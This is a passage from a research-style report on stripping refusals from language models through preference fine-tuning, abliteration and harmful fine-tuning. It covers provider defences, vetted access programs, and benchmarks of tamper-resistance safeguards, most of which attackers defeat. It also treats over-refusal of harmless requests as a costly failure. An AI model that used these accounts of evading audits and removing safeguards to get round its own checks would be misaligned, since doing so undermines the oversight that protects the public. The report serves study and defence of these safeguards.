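| Act as an obedient persona | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse first, then answer anyway | 0% | 98–100% |
| Refuse harmless questions, then answer them | 0% | 62–100% |

The filter flagged nothing because the data contained nothing unsafe. The five models reliably recognised the persona and the pattern of refusing before answering, which few honest customers would want. Only Claude Opus 4.7 ever flagged the over-refusal pairs, at a rate of 8 percent that varied widely between runs.

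OpenAI's own service apparently also detects some contrived patterns. For models in the GPT-4.1 family, it consistently blocked training on the data that first teach refusal and then undo it, but it accepted the job for GPT-4o. Yoon and colleagues suspect that OpenAI already knew about this pattern. The service accepted their over-refusal pairs on all four models.

More capable auditors might do somewhat better. None of the five models ever flagged the data in which every answer began with the same phrase of agreement, though someone comparing the examples would notice the repetition. The over-refusal pairs in Yoon's main experiment had this feature, but pairs without the phrase were nearly as effective, so learning to spot it would help an auditor little.

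The test also contained no data from honest customers, so it does not show how often the auditors would wrongly accuse one. An auditor that flagged every set of over-refusal pairs would have scored perfectly here without being able to tell malicious customers from honest ones. The detection rates for the contrived sets are more informative, because those sets have odd features that ordinary customers would rarely produce. Even so, a provider would need to know the false-alarm rate before acting on an auditor's flags.

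The problem extends beyond preference pairs. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that checking examples individually cannot reliably prevent misuse of fine-tuning when every example is harmless by itself.

### Testing the model after training

A provider can ignore purpose altogether and test the trained model on harmful prompts before releasing it to the customer. This can be cheap, because the changes that matter most are large. Harmful compliance in GPT-4o rose from 12 to 59 percent after Yoon's training. With one answer to each of 300 prompts, the standard error of the 12 percent is

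√(0.12 × 0.88 / 300) ≈ 0.019

or about 2 points, so a rise of 47 points would be unmistakable. Fifty prompts would be enough to reveal it.

OpenAI already tests its customers' models in this way, yet Yoon's models were available. According to OpenAI's guide *Direct Preference Optimization*, each of its 13 safety categories has a pass threshold, but the guide does not give these thresholds. Most of the categories concern hateful, sexual, violent or sensitive content, and only a few cover instructions for doing harm. A model could therefore become far more willing to explain how to commit a crime and still do well in most categories. The thresholds may also be lenient, to avoid blocking honest customers whose work involves such content.

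When a model fails the test, OpenAI tells the customer which categories caused the failure. An honest customer can use this to correct the data, though they must pay for another round of training, but a malicious one can use it to learn what the test catches. If a customer trained a model on wrongly refused XSTest prompts, as Yoon and colleagues did, the model would probably fail such a test even though the customer had done nothing wrong.

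Testing can also miss behaviour that the test prompts do not provoke. A malicious customer could try to train a model to behave normally unless the prompt contains an unusual phrase. But this would require stranger data than ordinary over-refusal pairs, so auditors would have more to find. Testing the model and inspecting the data is therefore more useful than doing either alone.

### Adding refusals to the data

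A provider could instead require every data set to include harmful prompts for which refusing is the better answer. The best evidence for this is the POROver experiment, in which a few such prompts were enough to keep harmful compliance almost unchanged. They added only about 8 percent to the data, so the extra training would cost the customer little. The evidence from supervised fine-tuning is less encouraging. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed refusals into ordinary instructions, they recovered less than half of the lost refusals.

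The provider should probably choose the harmful prompts itself. A shop or a clinic will not want to write them, and a malicious customer could satisfy the rule with prompts so blatant that the model would keep refusing them. The provider can also reuse one collection for all its customers.

The main drawback for honest customers is that the added refusals can make the model start refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones again, which is the mistake they are paying to remove. The provider would therefore have to measure both over-refusal and harmful compliance after training. Yoon and colleagues did not repeat their experiment with refusals added, so the number needed to cancel the effect of ten one-sided pairs is unknown.

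### Constraining the training

Other defences change the training procedure, usually by keeping the new model close to the original or by reducing the influence of examples that look harmful. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared six such methods with their own. They trained Llama 3 8B on either 1,000 school mathematics problems or the same set with a tenth replaced by harmful examples. In the table, the results for ordinary data show what an honest customer would lose under each defence. "Harmful answers" is the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that a classifier judged unsafe.

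| Method | Harmful answers, ordinary data | Harmful answers, 10% harmful data | Mathematics score, ordinary data | Training time, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.1 | 27.6 | 67.2 | 0.19 |
| Lisa | 11.3 | 14.8 | 69.4 | 0.42 |
| SafeGrad | 13.1 | 18.5 | 62.5 | 1.47 |
| ConstrainedSFT | 13.5 | 17.6 | 69.0 | 0.28 |
| AsFT | 15.0 | 16.1 | 50.5 | 0.69 |
| SPARD | 12.4 | 20.6 | 67.9 | 0.22 |
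| DSS | 13.5 | 16.8 | 59.8 | 0.27 |
| Surgery | 5.5 | 8.9 | 69.4 | 0.24 |

Every method reduced harmful answers when the data contained harmful examples, but some had serious drawbacks for honest customers. AsFT lowered the mathematics score by almost 17 points, and SafeGrad took nearly eight times as long as ordinary training. Surgery and Lisa did not reduce accuracy here, although Lisa needed 50% more memory.

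Surgery relies on a habit of the model's attention heads. Many heads give a large share of their attention to one token, usually the first. Liu and colleagues compare this share when a head processes harmful requests with harmful answers and when it processes harmful requests with refusals. During training they minimise

f(w) + (λ/H) · Σₕ max(0, aₕ,harmful − aₕ,refusal)

where f(w) is the customer's ordinary training loss, H is the number of heads, aₕ is head h's share in each case, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term penalises a head only if its share is larger for the harmful answers. The provider supplies the harmful requests and both kinds of answer, so the method also amounts to a hidden way of adding refusals to the data.

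The paper's explanation for its results is weaker than the results themselves. As harmful data rose from none to half of the total, the number of heads with a larger share for harmful answers rose only from 553 to 580 under one of the defences. The paper also contradicts itself on whether switching these heads off makes a model safer or more harmful. None of the methods was reliable in every setting. Another model, Gemma 2 9B, gave harmful answers 32.2 percent of the time when trained with Lisa, compared with 27.3 percent when trained with no defence. Surgery's results also depended on the size of the training steps. Smaller steps reduced harmful answers to 1.5 percent, but the mathematics score fell to 19.4.

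We can learn little about over-refusal training from these tests, because a customer who wants fewer refusals needs the model's refusals to change, unlike one who wants better mathematics. A defence that kept all refusals close to the original would also preserve the mistaken ones, and Liu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

With preference pairs, an honest customer can still achieve their purpose when the change is limited. DPO has its own constraint, β, which determines how large a margin is enough. Suppose a model refuses a harmless question half the time, its only alternative is to answer, and training stops when the loss reaches 0.1. With β at 0.5, the margin is then about 4.5, and the refusal rate has fallen to about 1 percent. With β at 0.1, the margin is about 22.5, and the model would refuse roughly once in six billion attempts, a far lower rate than an honest customer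 needs. The smaller change should also weaken refusal of harmful prompts less, but Yoon's experiments do not show by how much.

At present β does not work as a safeguard, because customers set it themselves. Google Cloud recommends a range and warns that lower values lead to more aggressive updates, but it presents β as a way to tune quality, not as a safety limit. A provider could enforce a minimum β or stop training once the refusals in the pairs became rare enough.

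Constraining only the beginnings of answers, as some defences do, would be less useful. In Yoon's experiments, harmful compliance rose sharply even when the helpful answers were the original model's own, because the increase came from making the refusals less likely.

### Filtering what the model writes

A provider that hosts the trained model can also check its answers before they reach the user. This addresses the harm directly, however the customer trained the model. Yoon and colleagues call such filters a useful last line of defence, but point out that a filter requires running another model alongside the first and fails when its classifier is inaccurate, its policies have gaps or users learn to evade it. They did not test a filter on their fine-tuned models.

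A filter's mistakes can undo the training for an honest customer. If the model learns to answer a shopkeeper's questions about common shoplifting methods but the filter blocks the answers, the shopkeeper is no better off. Anthropic's classifiers have done this, blocking some benign cybersecurity work even when the model itself rarely over-refused. A filter that checks the answer has an advantage over one that checks only the question, because it can detect when the answer contains no dangerous detail.

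Another defence has the original model write the first few words of each answer before the fine-tuned model continues. Refusals usually begin with the first word, so this could restore many refusals of harmful requests. It would also restore over-refusals, because the original model begins those the same way. It would do little against a model that a customer had trained to refuse first and then answer, one of the contrived methods in Yoon's detection test.

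### Where preference training is still for sale

These defences matter only where companies still sell fine-tuning, and OpenAI is leaving the market. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, on May 7, 2026, the company stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2 it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, and can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying models. The notice gives no reason, so it is not evidence that OpenAI considers fine-tuning unsafe.

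Google Cloud's documentation still offered preference training for Gemini in summer 2026. According to *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, the service accepts up to ten million examples per data set and trains adapters instead of the full weights. Using adapters does not alone protect a model, since Yoon's pairs did more damage to Llama-3.1 8B through adapters than through full fine-tuning.

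Microsoft's position is less clear. In February, Microsoft (2026) published a guide to DPO on its Foundry platform and extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers. But it later listed the GPT-4.1 family for retirement on October 14, so customers had fewer OpenAI models to train by the end of the year. Anyone with suitable hardware can still use DPO on an open-weight model, where no provider applies these checks.

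### Removing refusal to measure danger

Honest and malicious customers can use the same data for different purposes. Developers also deliberately remove refusal for reasons unrelated to causing harm. For example, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that testing only the released version of an open model is a mistake, because determined attackers will change it.

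The researchers first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers to unsafe requests. Refusal fell to nearly zero, while performance on difficult science questions held up. They then trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters, to be more capable in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used specialist data and a web browser, and the cybersecurity training used hacking exercises. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

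One biology test shows why the researchers removed refusal before testing the model's abilities. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, whereas the retrained model did better than human experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have learned how often it refused but almost nothing about what it could do. On other tests, such as finding errors in laboratory protocols, the retrained model scored below experts.

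OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a model it had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests, but it scored lower on the others and was weaker in cybersecurity. On biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the danger from existing open models, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

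OpenAI did not give the other open models the same malicious training, so their true worst case was probably higher and the comparison is more cautious than it looks. On the other hand, OpenAI was judging its own product, and an estimate based on 2025 methods is a weaker guide to what an attacker could do with the same weights later. OpenAI cannot recall the model if those methods improve.

The data, the training objective and the behaviour all matched those of an attempt to remove refusal for harmful purposes. An auditor who saw only the training job would have had good reason to flag it. The training was defensible because OpenAI did not release the retrained weights, not because of anything in the data.

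### Fewer refusals for users who prove who they are

Companies also sell lower-refusal models to vetted customers. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. At first, only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use it. OpenAI reasons that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as the model. The argument about identical data supports this approach, because identity can distinguish two customers whose requests look the same.

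Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, isolates the effect of refusal unusually well. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), this first version was "primarily trained to be more permissive" and not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI offered three levels of access:

| Level | Demonstrate a published software flaw | Try it on a live system |
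|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 for everyone | declines or is blocked | not shown |
| GPT-5.5 for verified defenders | complies | declines |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | complies | complies |

The classifiers around the model block verified defenders at the middle level less often. Those at the top level also get a model trained to refuse less, in return for stronger identity checks and monitoring.

Whether training a model to help test the security of live systems reduces over-refusal or removes refusal depends on who is asking. Refusing is a mistake if the person has the system owner's permission, but correct if an attacker uses the same words. The model often cannot tell the two apart, so the company checks customers' identities and lets the model comply with both. If a vetted account is stolen or its owner is dishonest, the model will refuse little on that subject. OpenAI therefore requires protection against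 phishing for the people and organisations with the most permissive access.

OpenAI gives examples of these differences but no refusal rates. It would be useful to know whether training GPT-5.5-Cyber to accept more security work also weakened its refusals on other subjects, as supervised fine-tuning and preference training have done in smaller models.

Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable is open to the public and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program as a way for verified organisations to use several other Claude models for security work. When Anthropic changes the safeguards around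 a model rather than the model itself, it can restore them for a customer who misuses the access.

Vetting has drawbacks for honest users. An established security company can prove who it is and what it does more easily than a student or an independent researcher can, so some of the people who run into over-refusal most often will be among the least able to get permission. Vetted customers also give up some privacy, because the provider cannot monitor for misuse without seeing how they use the model. OpenAI warns that its permissive models may be unavailable to customers who want it to store none of their data.

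### Models that anyone can download

People who cannot or will not go through vetting can download a model with refusal already removed. By mid-2026 Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, hosted over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Publicly shared models with refusal removed complied with 80 percent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19 percent for unmodified models.

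The count measures how many models are available, not how much they are used. It can include the same model several times in different file formats, and the number of ordinary models on the platform has grown too. The compliance figures, which average over models of differing quality, show that these models usually behave as their names suggest, but not always. The public versions that Young tested refused only about 1 percent of harmful prompts, although some of their answers may not have been useful.

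We also can't tell from a download why someone wants a model with refusal removed. Some users want help with a crime, while others study model safety, write violent fiction or are tired of seeing harmless questions refused. Abliteration helps the last group, since Young found that it almost always reduces over-refusal, but it also reduces refusals of harmful requests, which they don't need. Better-calibrated models might reduce demand from these users, but not from those who want no refusals at all.

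Once someone has downloaded the weights, no provider can inspect the training data, test the result, filter the answers or withdraw access. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, and it has to work without any information about why someone is trying to change them.

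## Tamper resistance and how well it holds

Several research groups have tried to build open-weight models whose safeguards survive fine-tuning and editing. Their results are hard to compare because each group chose its own attacks, limit on the attacker's effort and measure of harm.

### Resistance as a cost

Tamper resistance is the least cost at which an attacker can raise a model's harmful compliance above a set level while keeping the model useful. For a model with weights θ and a stated set of attacks A, it is

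R(θ) = min { cost(a) : a in A, H(a(θ)) ≥ h, U(a(θ)) ≥ u }

Here a(θ) is the model after attack a, H is its harmful compliance, and U is its score on a test of general ability. The levels h and u define what counts as harmful and as useful. The resources an attack needs can be measured in training steps, examples, computing time or money. If no attack in the set reaches both levels, the model has resisted that set, but an attack outside it may still reach both with few resources.

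Because R is a minimum, adding an attack to the set can lower it but never raise it. For the same reason, a safeguard against one attack increases resistance only if that attack was the cheapest. If a safeguard raises the price of fine-tuning a model into compliance from $50 to $5,000 but abliteration still costs $5, the model's resistance stays at $5.

It also matters whether the attacked model stays useful. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) let an attack on the model Qwen3-8B maximise harmful answers without regard to its other abilities, and the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59 to 18 percent. Such a model may agree to every request but give little useful help. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if it lowered this score by no more than a tenth.

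Tamper resistance is different from resistance to adversarial prompts, which leave the weights unchanged. A model could withstand every known jailbreak and still lose its refusals to a single weight edit. Refusing harmful requests at release is also no evidence of tamper resistance. The 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues abliterated had refused nearly all such requests beforehand.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make undoing them onerous. On this view, R is always finite, and the question is how much a safeguard can increase it.

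### Training refusal to survive an attack

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates fine-tuning attacks while the developer is still training the model. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for a few steps, then adjusts the original weights so that the copy would have kept refusing. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give a loss of the form

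L(θ) = E [ L_DPO(a(θ); y⁺, y⁻) ] + λ · L_retain(θ)

where a is a simulated attack, y⁺ is a refusal of a harmful request, and y⁻ is a harmful answer to it. The first term is the DPO loss of the attacked copy, so it falls when the model still prefers refusing after the attack. The second term, with weight λ, keeps harmless answers likely and holds the model's internal states for them close to the original ones. When Kuo and colleagues trained models with TAR, they simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps. A real attacker can train for thousands of steps, and the loss does not cover what happens in the later ones.

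Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) applies the same idea to abliteration. It deletes the refusal direction from the model's internal states during training and trains the model to refuse anyway. Another method, extended refusals, spreads the refusal across many positions in the answer rather than a few. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the tests that each method's developers ran. The ReFAT tests covered abliteration and four kinds of jailbreak, on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The extended-refusal tests covered only abliteration, on three models with two to seven billion parameters, and did not compare the method with any other defence.

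Kuo and colleagues developed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which comes closer to what an attacker would do. In each training round, they abliterate the model one layer at a time and find the layer where this makes harmful answers most likely. They then update the weights to make harmful answers less likely in the abliterated model, while a second loss term preserves ordinary answers in the unedited one. ART can be added to other safeguards, including TAR.

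Refusal aliases, which Truong (2026) introduced in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* in August, need no further training. They make the refusal direction harder to find by changing how the layers communicate. If W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the edit replaces it with

W′ = W + (A − R)ᵀ R W

The rows of R are the directions that best separate harmful from harmless requests in the matrix's output, and the rows of A are small random vectors called aliases. The edit removes W's output along R and writes the alias in its place. Truong then adjusts the matrices that read from the stream so that they respond to the alias much as they did to the original signal. Suppose a layer used to write (4,0) for a harmful request and now writes (0.02,−0.01). Later layers still trigger a refusal, but an attacker who compares average states finds almost no difference between harmful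 and harmless requests.

Truong tested the aliases against one form of abliteration on two models, using a score that is higher when a model is more inclined to refuse. Abliteration lowered this score from 10.0 to 5.7 in the original Llama 3 8B, but only from 10.2 to 7.8 with aliases. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without aliases and from 7.2 to −1.3 with them. However, Gemma's accuracy in school mathematics dropped from 56 to 34 percent, while Llama lost little. The paper also reports how often the models complied with harmful requests, but apparently only before abliteration, since the figure for the unprotected Gemma is 2 percent. It is therefore unclear how many harmful requests the attacked models would answer. The method works only if the developer applies it before the first release, because an attacker who has the original weights can abliterate those instead.

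### Making harmful training damage the model

SEAM, short for self-destructive model, trains a model so that fine-tuning it on harmful answers also makes it worse at everything else. The aim is to deny attackers a useful model. SEAM minimises the cosine similarity between the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and the gradient of the loss on harmless ones, along with other terms that make harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely.

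The reason follows from a single training step. An attacker who moves the weights by −η · g_harm changes the loss on harmless answers by approximately

−η · ⟨g_benign, g_harm⟩

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the inner product is negative and the change is positive. The model then gets worse at harmless tasks as it gets better at harmful ones, and the attacker may never reach the required level of usefulness.

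This calculation holds only near the released weights. After many training steps, the gradients may no longer oppose each other. The calculation also covers only attacks that follow the gradient of harmful answers, which excludes abliteration because it involves no training. SEAM is designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, and Kuo and colleagues found no earlier test of either SEAM or TAR against abliteration.

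### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous information, so that it has none to give even if it doesn't refuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering the pretraining text. They searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they deleted any document with at least two such terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining collection. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked these documents for the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

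*Deep Ignorance* describes models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data from which text about hazardous biology had been filtered out. The filtering lowered their scores on biology questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons, without a noticeable loss elsewhere. The models also withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. Training on unrelated text, which quickly undid another safeguard, did not restore the missing knowledge either.

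These models had no chat training and had never learned to refuse, so H in the definition measures how many dangerous questions they can answer, not how many they are willing to answer. The filtered models could still use information they had not learned, and they answered correctly when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal states when it processes harmful material, prevented this. But none of the models, with or without circuit breaking, withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. The researchers point out that someone who can find the passage can also read it, so the model may add little to the danger.

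Filtering is also less suited to protecting refusal itself. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that it can durably remove knowledge of whole scientific fields, but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusal. Writing a threatening letter, for example, takes no specialised knowledge that a developer could filter out of the training data. Casper and colleagues also note that Wallace's team found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, so results differ even for scientific knowledge.

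Removing knowledge after pretraining, usually called unlearning, has been less successful. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning methods tend to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods.

### Attackers who train longer or differently

Papers on safeguards have often reported resistance to thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but outside teams have found that the best safeguards last only a few hundred. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to apply the same attacks to every model. It covers nine attacks and 21 open-weight models of up to about eight billion parameters. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful or harmless data, and the ninth alters its internal states while it runs. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 configurations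 and kept the most harmful one that stayed within their limit on lost ability. They measured harm with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how fully, specifically and convincingly an answer meets a harmful request.

Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak in the training prompts, was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. Larger models, tested separately with fewer attacks, were no more resistant. Harmful fine-tuning brought a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with eight billion.

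Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with published safeguards, including ReFAT and TAR. Only TAR clearly lowered the worst score, by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18 percent on the test of general ability, compared with about 45 percent for the unprotected model. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. TamperBench compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack, so its limit on lost ability does not count the loss caused by the safeguard.

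Hossain and colleagues also trained seven safeguards themselves, on three models each, and none reliably withstood the attacks. They then tuned two of the safeguards against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful data. One of the two, Booster, simulates a harmful training step and penalises the progress it would make. It reduced Qwen3-8B's score under the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But it gave almost no protection against full-strength fine-tuning, after which models with any version of either safeguard still scored at least 0.82.

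Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, attribute this pattern to how developers build safeguards. They examined fifteen methods and found that each protects a model only against a limited kind of attack, such as small changes to its weights or states, or a short simulated attack. They then fine-tuned four models, each protected by six safeguards in turn, on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful than the released version, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. For Llama-3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one at 0.528.

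Some safeguards were stronger than others. VAA, which concentrates training on the safety examples a model handles worst, kept the model Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. But even before the attack, VAA lowered Zephyr's score for general ability from 0.66 to 0.43. Some other attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable. Each run used a single random seed, and the experiment did not include TAR or SEAM. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work on TAR in which changing the seed, training program or data set was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

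### Abliteration against safeguards built for fine-tuning

TamperBench's nine attacks do not include abliteration. Kuo and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1 8B protected by either SEAM or TAR. With SEAM, harmful compliance on HarmBench rose from 1 to 93 percent, nearly as high as the 97 percent they measured without a safeguard. With TAR, it rose only from 29 to 33 percent in their main comparison.

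These figures need care, because the attack produced 96 edited versions of each model, with different layers and strengths. A request counted as answered if any of the 96 versions gave a harmful answer. If each version answered a given request with a probability of only 3 percent, and the versions were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.97⁹⁶ ≈ 0.95

So a high figure could come from many edits that each rarely work. Kuo and colleagues therefore also tried smaller budgets, choosing edits either at random or by their success on a separate set of prompts. The table gives harmful compliance rates as percentages.

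| Test set and safeguard | No attack | 1 random edit | 1 selected edit | 5 selected edits | 10 selected edits | All 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SEAM | 1 | 5 | 8 | 90 | 93 | 93 |
| HarmBench, TAR | 29 | 30 | 40 | 56 | 61 | 77 |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0 | 4 | 84 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4 | 13 | 30 | 47 | 52 | 68 |
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2 | 4 | 58 | 69 | 70 | 73 |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 15 | 26 |

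Most random edits did little, but an attacker who tested them first could break SEAM with one edit on two of the test sets and five on HarmBench. The edited model also stayed useful, since one selected edit lowered its score on a general knowledge test only from 63.0 to 61.5 percent. Still, an attacker with five versions has to recognise which answer is right, which is difficult for someone who needs the model because they lack the knowledge.

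The results for TAR are less clear. The table gives 77 percent on HarmBench for the full search, but the main comparison gives 33 percent, and the main text does not explain the difference. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the budget test, in which even five random edits reached 52 percent. In another experiment with the same original model, abliteration brought TAR to 83 percent on BeaverTails instead of 26. TAR seems to make abliteration harder in some training runs, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The TAR model is also much less capable than the original, scoring 47.4 percent on the general knowledge test before any attack, compared with 68.0 percent.

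ART did better against abliteration, the attack it simulates. In a small Gemma model, the rate of harmful compliance after abliteration was 93 percent without a safeguard and 49 percent with ART. Adding ART to other safeguards reduced the rate from 80 to 64 percent for SEAM and from 76 to 55 percent for TAR.

Brugere and colleagues tested several of these methods against a wider range of attacks, including one that removes several directions and an automatic search for the best layers and strengths. On Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary abliteration gave a StrongREJECT score of 0.80 without a safeguard, 0.73 with ReFAT and 0.16 with ART. Under the automatic search, the scores were 0.85 without a safeguard, 0.85 with ReFAT and 0.60 with ART. Much of ART's protection therefore disappeared when the attack differed from the one used in training. With refusal aliases, the score stayed below 0.07 for every edit,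 but only 54 percent of the model's replies were coherent. Incoherent replies also score low, so a model can appear safe by this measure even when it is useless to everyone, including the attacker.

Their own method, INSEP, tries to remove the signal from which abliteration calculates the refusal direction. It trains the model to reduce

d = (m_harmful − m_harmless)² / (v_harmful + v_harmless)

where m and v are the mean and variance of each group's internal states along that direction. Other terms preserve the model's refusals and its ordinary answers. If the two groups overlap along the direction, removing it should have little effect. INSEP scored 0.05 under ordinary abliteration and 0.17 under the automatic search, with nearly all replies coherent. These are the best results in the comparison, but its developers ran the comparison, and they did not test an attacker who optimises a new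 direction on the protected model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) takes another approach and plants a strong false signal for the attacker to remove, but it appeared too late for Brugere and colleagues to include it.

### Removing information does not guarantee resistance

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) proves that even if a model contains no information about a dangerous subject, an attacker won't necessarily need many steps to teach it that subject. The success of filtering suggests that there might be such a guarantee, because the attacker should have to teach the model from the beginning.

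They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when two things are statistically independent. Consider a model with one weight a that outputs ax, where x is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer is x itself. With a at 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is

L(a) = ½ (a − 1)²

Its gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is always right. The attacker needed only one step, even though the information was zero, because the model's input already contained what it needed and the missing weight was easy to learn. A real language model is far more complicated, but a guarantee based on information alone would have to cover this case too.

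The speed of an attack also depends on how a model's weights are scaled. Suppose a model computes abx with two weights. The pairs (1,1) and (10,0.1) give exactly the same outputs, but a small gradient step changes the product ab in proportion to

a² + b²

This is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the same step changes the output about fifty times as much with the second pair. An attacker can therefore rescale the weights before training and may need fewer steps, even though rescaling doesn't change the information in the model.

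Rosati and colleagues multiplied one set of attention weights in the *Deep Ignorance* models by a constant and divided another set by it, which left the outputs unchanged. They then fine-tuned the models for 293 steps on questions about dangerous biology, with three random seeds. The table gives average accuracy and the median number of steps before a model answered 60 percent of the training questions correctly.

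| Model | Accuracy, training questions | Accuracy, new questions | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's advantage on the training questions, and slowed the unfiltered model's training enough that it looked more resistant than the filtered one. This is a serious problem for any measure of tamper resistance that counts training steps. A developer could rescale a model to improve its score, but the model would be no safer because an attacker could simply undo the rescaling.

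The evidence against filtering itself is weaker. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one, although the variation between runs was almost as large. The attack was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original tests. In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the earlier resistance an artefact of how the weights are written, but later limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget. They also say filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack. A guarantee would need to limit how quickly any allowed attack can progress, as well as how much the released model knows.

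### Which costs have risen

Some safeguards make particular attacks harder, but the easiest successful attack determines a model's resistance. Brugere and colleagues measured this on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives StrongREJECT scores after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning and after the most effective kind of abliteration.

| Safeguard | Harmful fine-tuning | Most effective abliteration |
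|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| ReFAT | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| INSEP | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| ART | 0.76 | 0.05 |

ART and INSEP blocked most of the harm from abliteration, but a short training run brought every version to about the same score as the unprotected model. An attacker who can use either technique would therefore need little more than that training run to get past any of these safeguards. The four methods were not designed to resist fine-tuning, so this is a limit on what they cover rather than a failure at their intended task.

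Combining safeguards helps somewhat. When Kuo and colleagues added ART to TAR in Llama-3.1 8B, the model complied with 43 percent of harmful BeaverTails requests after fine-tuning, compared with 77 percent for the unprotected model. After abliteration, it complied with 67 percent, compared with 99 percent for the unprotected model. Filtering has withstood much longer fine-tuning than any of these methods, but only for specialised knowledge, and not when the attacker also supplies the missing facts. No safeguard in these studies has stopped every attack tried while leaving the model as useful as before.

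Making the attack harder may still deter people from removing a model's refusals themselves, but it protects less well against their downloading a model that someone else has altered. One person who succeeds can publish the altered model, and others can then use it without repeating the attack.

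## Whether reducing over-refusal weakens tamper resistance

A developer who reduces over-refusal before releasing an open-weight model might also make its remaining refusals easier for other people to remove. The argument for this worry has three premises:

1. The model's safeguard works through refusal.
2. Reducing over-refusal also weakens the tendency to refuse harmful requests.
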